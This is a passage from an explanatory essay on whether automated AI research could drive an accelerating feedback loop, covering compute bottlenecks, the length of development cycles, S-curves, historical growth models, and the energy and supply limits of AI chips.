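Only the combination of the highest rate and the highest gain passes the threshold. Even that result is doubtful, because companies may have had to raise research effort more than threefold a year to get tenfold progress, which would make r lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave that growth out of their estimate because they don't know how much of the research budget it represents.

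METR's newer findings are hard to reconcile with this model. The computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the two together improve about 13.5-fold a year. To double the rate at which the ECI rises, they would have to improve about 180-fold a year (13.5 squared). METR found that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration, so the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms would have to be growing about 40-fold a year, far above any published estimate. Either software progress at Anthropic has become extraordinarily fast, or the ECI no longer rises with computing and efficiency as it used to.

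The loop is therefore probably below the threshold, but not by a safe margin. METR's doubling doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's staff and chip supply were growing at the same time.

### Do AI researchers need more chips for their experiments?

Even if AI could do all the thinking in AI research, the ideas would still need testing, and tests use chips. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went mostly to experiments.

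How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution between them. In the illustration below, thinking and experimental computing start out equally important, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking while the number of chips stays the same.

| Increase in thinking | Research effort if elasticity is 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
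|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, so the feedback loop dies out however capable the AI researchers become. The fixed supply of chips limits research effort only slightly if the elasticity is 2.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from how AI companies used researchers and computing as their relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and add that it's unclear whether experiments need more computing as models get bigger.

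In a Forethought study, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a world in which AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. They accept that the shortage of computing would slow progress but think there are plausible ways around it. Better algorithms could ease the shortage, as they have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If an experiment that needs 1,000 chips today needs only 500 after the next improvement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

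This works if small experiments are informative enough. But if researchers can trust an idea only after testing it in a training run nearly as big as the real one, better algorithms don't help in the same way. Companies tend to use efficiency gains to improve the model rather than shrink the run, so a fixed number of chips allows only a fixed number of large tests a year, however good the algorithms are.

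Results from small tests don't always hold at full scale. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

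AI could also save computing by choosing better experiments, but the evidence for this is mixed too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had Claude suggest a next step without seeing what happened later. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model in November 2025. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore help catch mistakes, but the test doesn't show that it chooses experiments better than a good researcher.

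Buying more AI labour seems to bring diminishing returns quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already heavily optimised. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. In a similar test at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made the training code run 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that such gains depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tests.

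*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls for experimental evidence on this dispute. The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The version with AI labour looks the most promising, because a company can change a team's supply of it overnight without hiring or firing anyone.

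## How long does one turn of the loop take, and why does that matter?

Whether a loop can accelerate depends on how much each turn adds to the next, and how quickly it accelerates also depends on how long each turn takes. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out an early example in which the turns keep getting shorter.

Ord gives a simplified version, in which computers do all the work of making computers faster. As with Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips, each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so speed would reach infinity after four years.

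Solomonoff's own equations also include money. The price of computing halves every four years at first, and computer scientists keep buying AI researchers at the falling price. If one year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have, the equations reach infinity after about 4.5 years. With a hundredth of that budget, they take about 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't expect a real infinity. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and there was no guarantee that more would arrive on time.

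Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The table shows computer speed, starting at 1, with and without this minimum.

| Year | Every doubling takes 2 years | Doublings speed up, six-month floor | Doublings speed up, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | infinite |
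| 6 | 8 | 256 | no value |
| 10 | 32 | 65,536 | no value |

With the floor, growth stops accelerating after year 3 and becomes exponential. Computers then get four times as fast every year, whereas transistor counts grow 41% a year under Moore's law.

### Infinity requires turns that shrink towards zero

The equations for hyperbolic growth assume that each small improvement immediately helps produce the next. Real loops move in steps, because a half-trained model or a half-built chip doesn't help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of one full turn the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics.

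Close to the infinite date, it makes a big difference whether gains feed back in steps or continuously. With continuous feedback, the hyperbola that starts out growing by 2% a year reaches infinity in year 50. If its gains feed back only once a year, the level in year 50 is about 18 times the starting level. It passes a million times the starting level in year 57 and 20 billion times in year 58. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite on every date.

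Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a finite date only if the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the gains from those turns add up to more than any limit. If the turns take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, so growth can't reach infinity by any finite date, however much each turn adds. But if the first turn takes 1 year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into two years, and adding the same small amount each time is enough to reach infinity.

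Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per turn can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the code that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But a better scaffold is only a small part of a better AI system, and this loop would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines can take decades. If each turn improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces slow human steps, then continue as a fast exponential, and finally level off near some ceiling. Even if the curve kept its shape, research that ran ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year.

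Burtsev finds a similar limit in a model with a fixed delay. If the reproduction number is 1.5, adding researchers or chips can't make the effect of a small improvement grow more than 1.5-fold per development cycle. The limit is therefore 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold with three-month cycles. To go faster, a laboratory has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

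### A short doubling time can hide a long turn

Suppose one laboratory finishes a model every three months, each twice as good as the last, while another finishes one a year, each 16 times as good as the last. Both have a doubling time of three months, but the second has a generation time of a year. If the second laboratory's next two models are 256 times and then 65,536 times as good as their predecessors, its doubling time falls to about six weeks and then to about three weeks. It still finishes only one model a year, so its progress can't become infinite by any finite date. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

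Chip sales show the same gap. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A new chip factory takes years to build. If it takes three, the computing power sold each quarter grows nearly 16-fold at that rate before the factory makes its first chips. The recent growth must therefore have come largely from better chips, from factories that companies had already planned, and presumably from existing factories that switched to AI chips. It doesn't show that one turn of a hardware loop takes nine months.

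### Months for software, years for factories

Software has the shortest turns. Fine-tuning a model can take days, but a training run for a new frontier model can take three months or more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before that run: experiments at various scales, making synthetic data, and training models that a company never releases.

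Training runs have also been getting longer, the opposite of what Ord's theorem requires. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier runs had lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, and expected this to stop at around nine months, probably by about 2027. A developer who starts earlier gets more training time but has to use older algorithms and chips. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips by 35%, the two effects balance at 8.6 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, they would balance at about 4.6 months. Faster software progress would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their longest runs, but not to shrink them towards zero.

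The length of a training run matters for forecasts of a very fast software loop. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and the returns to research stayed at recent estimates. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a doubling would take about two weeks. The last four doublings together would take just over three months, roughly the length of one training run now. To keep that pace, developers would have to improve models without retraining them, make training runs much shorter, or get a 16-fold gain from a single run. Chan and colleagues suggest repeated improvements after training and more efficient training as ways around the delay, but say it's unclear how far either can go.

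Chips take longer. Even OpenAI's Jalapeño, which was designed quickly, should take more than three years from the first hires until most of the chips are made. A factory can often start making a new design right away, but a new manufacturing technology may require machines that first have to be built and installed.

The production loop is slower still, because it includes building the factories. Forethought points out that automating the final assembly of a factory would shorten only the last part of the wait. Before that, other companies have to make the factory's equipment and the machines that make that equipment.

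Nobody knows how short this loop could become. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in days. This shows that physical things can copy themselves quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and making general-purpose chips might take much longer.

### The slowest loops may be the strongest

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely each loop is to sustain an acceleration by itself once machines do all of its work. The table shows these probabilities and roughly how long one turn of each loop takes.

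| Loop | What takes the time | Length of a turn | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | Days for fine-tuning, months for a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Design, new equipment, making the chips | One to several years | 65% |
| Chip production | Building factories and their machines | Years | 80% |

The probabilities depend on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. For software, Forethought cites estimates from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for one kind of problem-solving software. Its preferred value is 1.2, but the range of 0.4 to 3.6 is wide enough on both sides of 1 that acceleration is about as likely as not.

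For chip technology, Forethought starts with the historical r of about 5 and adjusts it several times. It assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the research input, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable AI, which might double r to 6. Forethought then cuts r by about a third because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and by a bit more because current chip technology is approaching its limits. The result is still well above 1, but Forethought gives a probability of only 65%, which suggests that it doesn't put much trust in these adjustments. That caution seems wise.

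The argument for chip production depends less on research. Since robots could build more robots, r is about 1 even without new ideas, and better robots would raise it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. They exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, because Forethought wanted to estimate only what the technology allows. This omission probably matters most for production, since a factory needs land, permits and a power supply, while a software team can work with the chips it already has.

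So the fastest loop has the weakest case for acceleration. The loops can also help one another, and Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. In one of its scenarios, software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst and then slows, and progress accelerates again as the hardware loops gain speed. In another, the software burst is large enough to shorten the work on chips and factories, so progress doesn't noticeably pause. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives similar timescales, with a software explosion lasting months and a more gradual one in chips and robots lasting five to 20 years.

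### Why more researchers can't shorten every project

Some steps in research have to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in training need the results of earlier ones, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Suppose a project takes ten experiments in sequence, each lasting a week. With 1,000 times as many researchers and chips, a laboratory could test 1,000 variants every week, but the project would still take ten weeks. The laboratory could avoid waiting by testing every possible sequence at once, but with ten options at each step that would take ten billion runs.

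Better tools can let more researchers work at the same time. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes in parallel, and software for coordinating AI agents lets a project use more agents. If these tools improve more slowly than the research workforce grows, but faster than the technology itself, Trammell's model still produces an explosion, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

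We can't tell from the history of AI research which of these will happen. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.4 in their calculation, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is the reverse of a crowding penalty. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. A limit on parallel work would lengthen that further. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

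Trammell doesn't claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI researchers might coordinate much better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. They could become better researchers as well as more numerous. A researcher with good research taste, meaning a good sense of which experiments are worth running, might finish the ten-week project with five experiments.

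*TasteVal* (2026) provides some evidence for this reply. It estimates that with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an AI system's research taste becomes worth twice as much experimental computing. An earlier set of assumptions for the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development, used about 8 points. With the new figure, improving taste alone makes research speed up faster and faster in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. That increase depends on the recent rate continuing throughout the forecast, and on assumptions about parts of research taste that *TasteVal* didn't measure.

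Better taste reduces the number of experiments but not the time each one takes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. Trammell argues that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten a sequence of calculations that depend on one another. Such chips would have to come from the hardware loop, where a turn still takes years.

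## Why do fast growth curves usually bend, and what can an early curve tell us?

Fast growth usually bends because it uses something up. Bacteria in a dish run out of food, a popular gadget runs out of people who don't own one, and engineers run out of easy improvements. The simplest equation for this is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

This is Ord's equation for the S-curve with its terms rearranged. The term kA alone would give exponential growth at the rate k, and K is the ceiling. A/K is the fraction of the ceiling already reached, and 1 − A/K is the fraction that remains. The percentage growth rate therefore falls to half of k when A is half of K, and to zero when A equals K.

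### Early data can't locate the ceiling

At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than on an exponential curve. A technology that would otherwise improve by 40% a year improves by 39.6%, and measurements of chips and economies aren't precise enough to detect the difference.

The table shows how badly this affects estimates of the ceiling, even for a forecaster who knows k exactly and knows that the curve is logistic. The forecaster measures the growth rate, as a share of k, with an error of up to five percentage points either way.

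| Current level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of k | True ceiling, relative to the current level | Ceilings the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100 times | 17 times or more, or no ceiling |
| 5% | 95% | 20 times | 10 times or more, or no ceiling |
| 10% | 90% | 10 times | 7 to 20 times |
| 25% | 75% | 4 times | 3.3 to 5 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 1.8 to 2.2 times |

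The estimate becomes useful only when most of the growth is over. Real forecasters do worse, because they have to estimate k from the same data and many S-curves don't have the logistic shape. They can also mistake a temporary dip for the approach of a ceiling.

Even the halfway point is easy to miss. A technology that starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every two years reaches half the ceiling after about 13 years. Exponential growth would have taken it only twice as high by then, so it is one doubling, or two years, behind the exponential. People could easily blame that lag on one disappointing product generation, even though the technology has only one doubling left.

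### How a series of S-curves can keep rising

A single technology usually levels off because it relies on one physical principle, which has limits. Some early computers used relays, switches that had to move a piece of metal, which limited their speed. Vacuum tubes had no moving parts and switched much faster, but they ran hot and burned out. Transistors were smaller, cooler and more reliable, but people still had to wire them together one by one. Integrated circuits removed that step by putting the transistors and the wiring on a single piece of silicon. When individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, designers put more of them side by side. Computing kept improving because each technology had more room to improve than the one it replaced.

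The long-run pace then depends on the successors. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling 100 times as high as the last one's. Computing improves by an average of 58% a year if a successor takes over every 10 years, but by only 26% if one takes over every 20 years. The growth rate rises only if successors arrive sooner or raise the ceiling by a larger factor. A smooth exponential trend can therefore consist entirely of S-curves, and its smoothness isn't evidence that another successor is coming.

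To replace an old technology, a new one must work on a different principle with a higher performance limit, and it needs customers who will pay for it while it is still worse in most ways. Early transistors were expensive, but hearing aid makers wanted them because they were small and used little power. The new technology also has to be ready before the old one stalls.

When one technology levels off, a better one doesn't always replace it. Jets made airliners much faster than propellers had, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Parallel processors are only a partial success, because they speed up work that programmers can divide up but do little for calculations that have to run in order. The usual list of computing technologies also makes progress look more reliable than it was, because it leaves out the candidates that failed. AI may help engineers find successors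 faster, but somebody still has to build and test them.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population since the time of Christ and extended it to predict that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, but the curve fitted the past very well. That date has now passed, and world population is a little over eight billion.

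The curve predicted population well for a surprisingly long time. Population was ahead of it in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break at around 2000. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, while the hyperbola required about 2.4%. Anyone who compared only population size with the forecast would have noticed the bend about 30 years late.

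The economist Michael Kremer later explained why the hyperbola had fitted. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), he assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until technology can feed no more people. Population growth then follows technological growth, so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This feedback loop is like the one in computer design, with people in place of computers.

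| Year | World population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

In Kremer's data, growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The oldest numbers are very rough, and McEvedy and Jones, who compiled many of them, acknowledged that some were guesses. However, Kremer found the same pattern in three other sets of estimates. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people developed technology faster, which is harder to explain as an error in the world totals.

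The bend came from people having fewer children, not from a shortage of food or land. In Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and above some level of income people have fewer children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

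So the logistic equation is a poor guide to this case. It describes growth that slows as it nears a ceiling, but growth can also slow because one link in the feedback loop breaks. More output used to lead to more people, but then it began to make people richer instead. Von Foerster could not have predicted this change from the 2,000-year curve, although birth rates in rich countries had already been falling for decades.

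### The same history as a forecast of faster growth

Several economists think the long acceleration could resume. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the most direct argument. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Falling birth rates then broke this loop, which would explain why income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant rate. If AI can replace people in both production and research, the loop can restart, because extra output can pay for more AI systems instead of supporting more people.

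The history is decent evidence that growth accelerates when output keeps producing more inventors. But it can't show that AI systems will be adequate inventors, and this argument depends on that assumption as heavily as the newer growth models do. Davidson also discusses the objections that growth of 30% a year is far faster than any on record, that no sector of the economy shows signs of it, and that a few tasks machines can't do might hold back the rest. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey showed them only twentieth-century data, though, and didn't ask about extreme outcomes. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

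Roodman fits world output since 10,000 BC to a hyperbola with random shocks. In this model, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In one simulated history, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, however, the model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

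Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could shoot upwards or collapse. He doesn't believe output will become infinite. When he fits the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, while four readings since 1990 are low. These clustered errors are a good reason not to trust the model's predicted date, because they suggest that the way the economy grows changed, first with the industrial revolution and later, perhaps, with the fall in births.

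In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) models growth as a series of exponentials instead of a single hyperbola. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy is moving towards a doubling time of about six years. In each new period, output grew more than 100 times as fast as in the one before. If another period continued the pattern, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

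This narrow range comes from only three earlier jumps, one of which starts from the growth of animal brains. When Hanson divides the same history into four periods of economic growth instead of three, the next doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. In the preferred version, the method also dates the next jump to 1976 or 1996, but no such jump occurred in either year. In a later abstract, Hanson says the record only "weakly" suggests such a jump within a century.

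Hanson observes that processes that grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down once the economy's size starts to limit them. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argues that one technology is unlikely to bring very fast growth quickly, because it would have to make almost every kind of investment more productive. The essay suggests that many technologies together might bring such growth in about a century and a half.

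Other economists question whether growth is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If TFP starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, the growth rate falls gradually between rare jumps, and another jump remains possible.

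People can describe much the same history as a hyperbola, a few exponentials or a few straight lines. These descriptions are hard to tell apart using past data, but they imply very different futures. We can learn more from evidence about what used to turn output into new ideas, why that changed, and whether AI can do the same job.

### Growth spurts

AI may also accelerate its own development for a while and then run out of things to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, and they think this is likely to cause "growth spurts". Even if the feedback loop is correctly measured as strong enough to sustain acceleration during a spurt, it can later become too weak to do so.

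One reason growth curves bend is that some technologies have a low limit on how much they can improve. A kernel is a small program that handles a heavily used calculation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, even the most capable AI can make it only twice as fast. Some other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve. Engineers can often calculate a kernel's maximum speed from the chip's specifications, which is far more reliable than estimating it from a curve of past gains.

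A spurt can also end because another part of the work becomes the constraint. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of computing. AI makes the first step ten times as efficient, which cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold gain in that step cuts the total only to 50.5. The first gain made training 82% more efficient, and the second added just 9%, although both improved the step tenfold. Progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other step.

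The early gains may well come from the parts of the research with the least room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect bigger boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as when developers make a finished model run more efficiently. Checking a new model architecture takes many more, because the model has to be trained. The recent doubling in the pace of Anthropic's models would therefore be stronger evidence of lasting acceleration if it came from many parts of the research than if it came mostly from faster kernels. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which types of algorithm AI helps most, which would make it possible to distinguish these cases. A series of spurts could still keep overall progress going, as a series of technologies did for computing, but only if AI can move on to the harder parts in time.

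### The ceiling may be very far away

We can know that a curve will eventually bend and still know little about how much growth comes first. Ord points out that the limit on an intelligence explosion could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

With a hyperbola, the height of the ceiling hardly affects when growth reaches it. A hyperbola that starts out growing by 2% a year passes 1,000 times its starting level shortly before year 50, and a million times only 18 days later. An exponential with the same starting rate would need about 345 years for each thousandfold gain. Real loops can't complete their cycles that quickly, so they would need more than 18 days, but a higher ceiling could still allow much more growth in a fairly short time.

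A decade of explosive growth, at 30% a year, would raise world output about 14-fold, far less than a millionfold. An S-curve that levelled off at 20 or 30 times today's output could therefore include such a decade.

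## Which physical and economic limits could stop the loop?

Factories, power grids and budgets limit progress in computers much more tightly than physics does. With roughly today's technology, chips could probably become a couple of hundred times as energy-efficient. But the companies that make memory for AI chips have already sold almost everything they can produce, and spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy for more than a few years. Unlike the limits set by thermodynamics, these nearer limits may be temporary, because people can build more memory factories.

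### The least energy a computation can use

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and physics sets a minimum for part of it. When a computer erases a bit, it forces a memory cell that could have held a 0 or a 1 into one known state. The computer can't destroy that information without releasing some heat into its surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

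E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, according to *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026). At that minimum, one joule, the energy a one-watt lamp uses in a second, would erase about 350 billion billion bits.

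*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy a modern logic gate uses to switch at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times Landauer's bound. Chips can't close this gap completely, because the random motion of atoms would often flip a bit stored with only the minimum energy.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. They then ask how efficient chips could get if engineers kept the basic technology, in which silicon transistors throw away their electric charge each time they switch. Their model adds the energy of switching the transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them. For each quantity they choose a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches for one 4-bit calculation, and draw random combinations from those ranges. (They print the bound as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules,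 which leaves out the ln 2, but the ranges are far too wide for this to matter.)

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips can become about 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have recently become about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, they would reach the low end of the range around 2035, the central estimate around 2039, and the high end around 2044. But if the design loop made progress ten times as fast, the 207-fold gain would take only about 19 months, so the limit could end an acceleration soon after it began.

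### Moving data and removing heat

Chips use much of their energy to move data. The table uses typical figures from Ho and colleagues for the energy per bit for the two kinds of movement.

| Step | Energy, in trillionths of a joule |
|---|---|
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | 0.15 |
| Sending a 16-bit number across the chip | 9.6 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from main memory | 80 |

Reading a number from memory takes about as much energy as 530 calculations, so an efficient chip has to use each number many times before fetching another. The wires that carry the data are hard to improve, and the charge they need per centimetre at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the wires' energy use 49-fold, but Ho and colleagues treat 0.1 volts as the lowest realistic value because transistors no longer switch off cleanly at very low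 voltages.

Computers are also limited by how fast they can move data. Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do up to 50 million billion simple operations a second and read about 22 trillion bytes a second from memory, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). It therefore needs to do nearly 2,300 operations with each byte it reads to run at full speed. A program that does only 500 reaches at most 22% of that speed, and faster arithmetic wouldn't help it. Sharma notes that Rubin's arithmetic isn't clearly more energy-efficient than that of the previous generation, Blackwell, because each chip draws about twice as much power. Rubin's advantage comes mostly from faster memory and faster links between chips.

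Designers can shorten the wires by packing circuits closer together or stacking them in layers, but then the heat has less surface to escape through. An H100 already turns 700 watts of electricity into heat, most of it in about eight square centimetres of silicon. That is roughly ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate produces. Spreading the circuits out makes cooling easier but lengthens the wires, which delays signals. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of the H100's clock.

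The chips also use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If they needed no power and nothing else changed, the same electricity would support only 1.7 times as much computing. The real gain would be larger because the chips would also need less cooling, but the processors and networks around them would have to improve too.

### Ceilings beyond today's chips

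A different kind of chip might come much closer to Landauer's bound. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers has to erase about ten bits, which would allow roughly three million times as many operations per joule as today's chips. That figure leaves no margin for reliability. If each erasure takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, the possible improvement falls to between 30,000 and 300,000 times.

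Reversible computers could in principle do better still. They keep enough information to run every step backwards, so they erase very little and the bound hardly applies to them. Building them would require engineers to redesign the devices thoroughly, and Ho and colleagues leave reversible computers out of their estimate.

The human brain is some evidence that chips could be far more energy-efficient than they are today. It runs on about 20 watts and, by Sharma's figures, does 50 to 5,000 times as many operations per joule as AI hardware in real use. The range is wide because researchers don't agree on what counts as one operation in a brain.

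Forethought also estimates limits for electricity and software. The last column of the table below shows how long it would take to reach each limit at a recent or illustrative pace.

| What improves | Room for improvement | Time to use it up |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency with current chip technology | 200 times | 16 years at 40% a year |
| Energy efficiency up to Landauer's bound | 3 million times | 44 years at 40% a year |
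| Electricity for AI, using sunlight that reaches Earth | 300,000 times | 18 years, doubling every year |
| Efficiency of AI software | 1 trillion times | 25 years, tripling every year |

The software estimate is the most speculative. Forethought guesses that training GPT-6, a future model, would take 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that ratio by 10,000 to 10 billion because the brain's training data and algorithms could be much better. This assumes that a computation in the model is about as useful as one in the brain. The true limit could easily be thousands of times higher or lower.

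### Chips, memory and the machines that print them

The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that sales of new computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since. Because the stock is the sum of past sales, its growth should fall towards that slower rate unless sales growth picks up.

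Shortages have moved from one part of the chip to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the shortage eased within about a year. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses.

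High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside each AI processor, became the next bottleneck. The three big suppliers have sold nearly all their output, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

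In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers, so they could still get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. If AI's use of these wafers doubled every year and total production stayed flat, AI would take nearly all of them by 2028.

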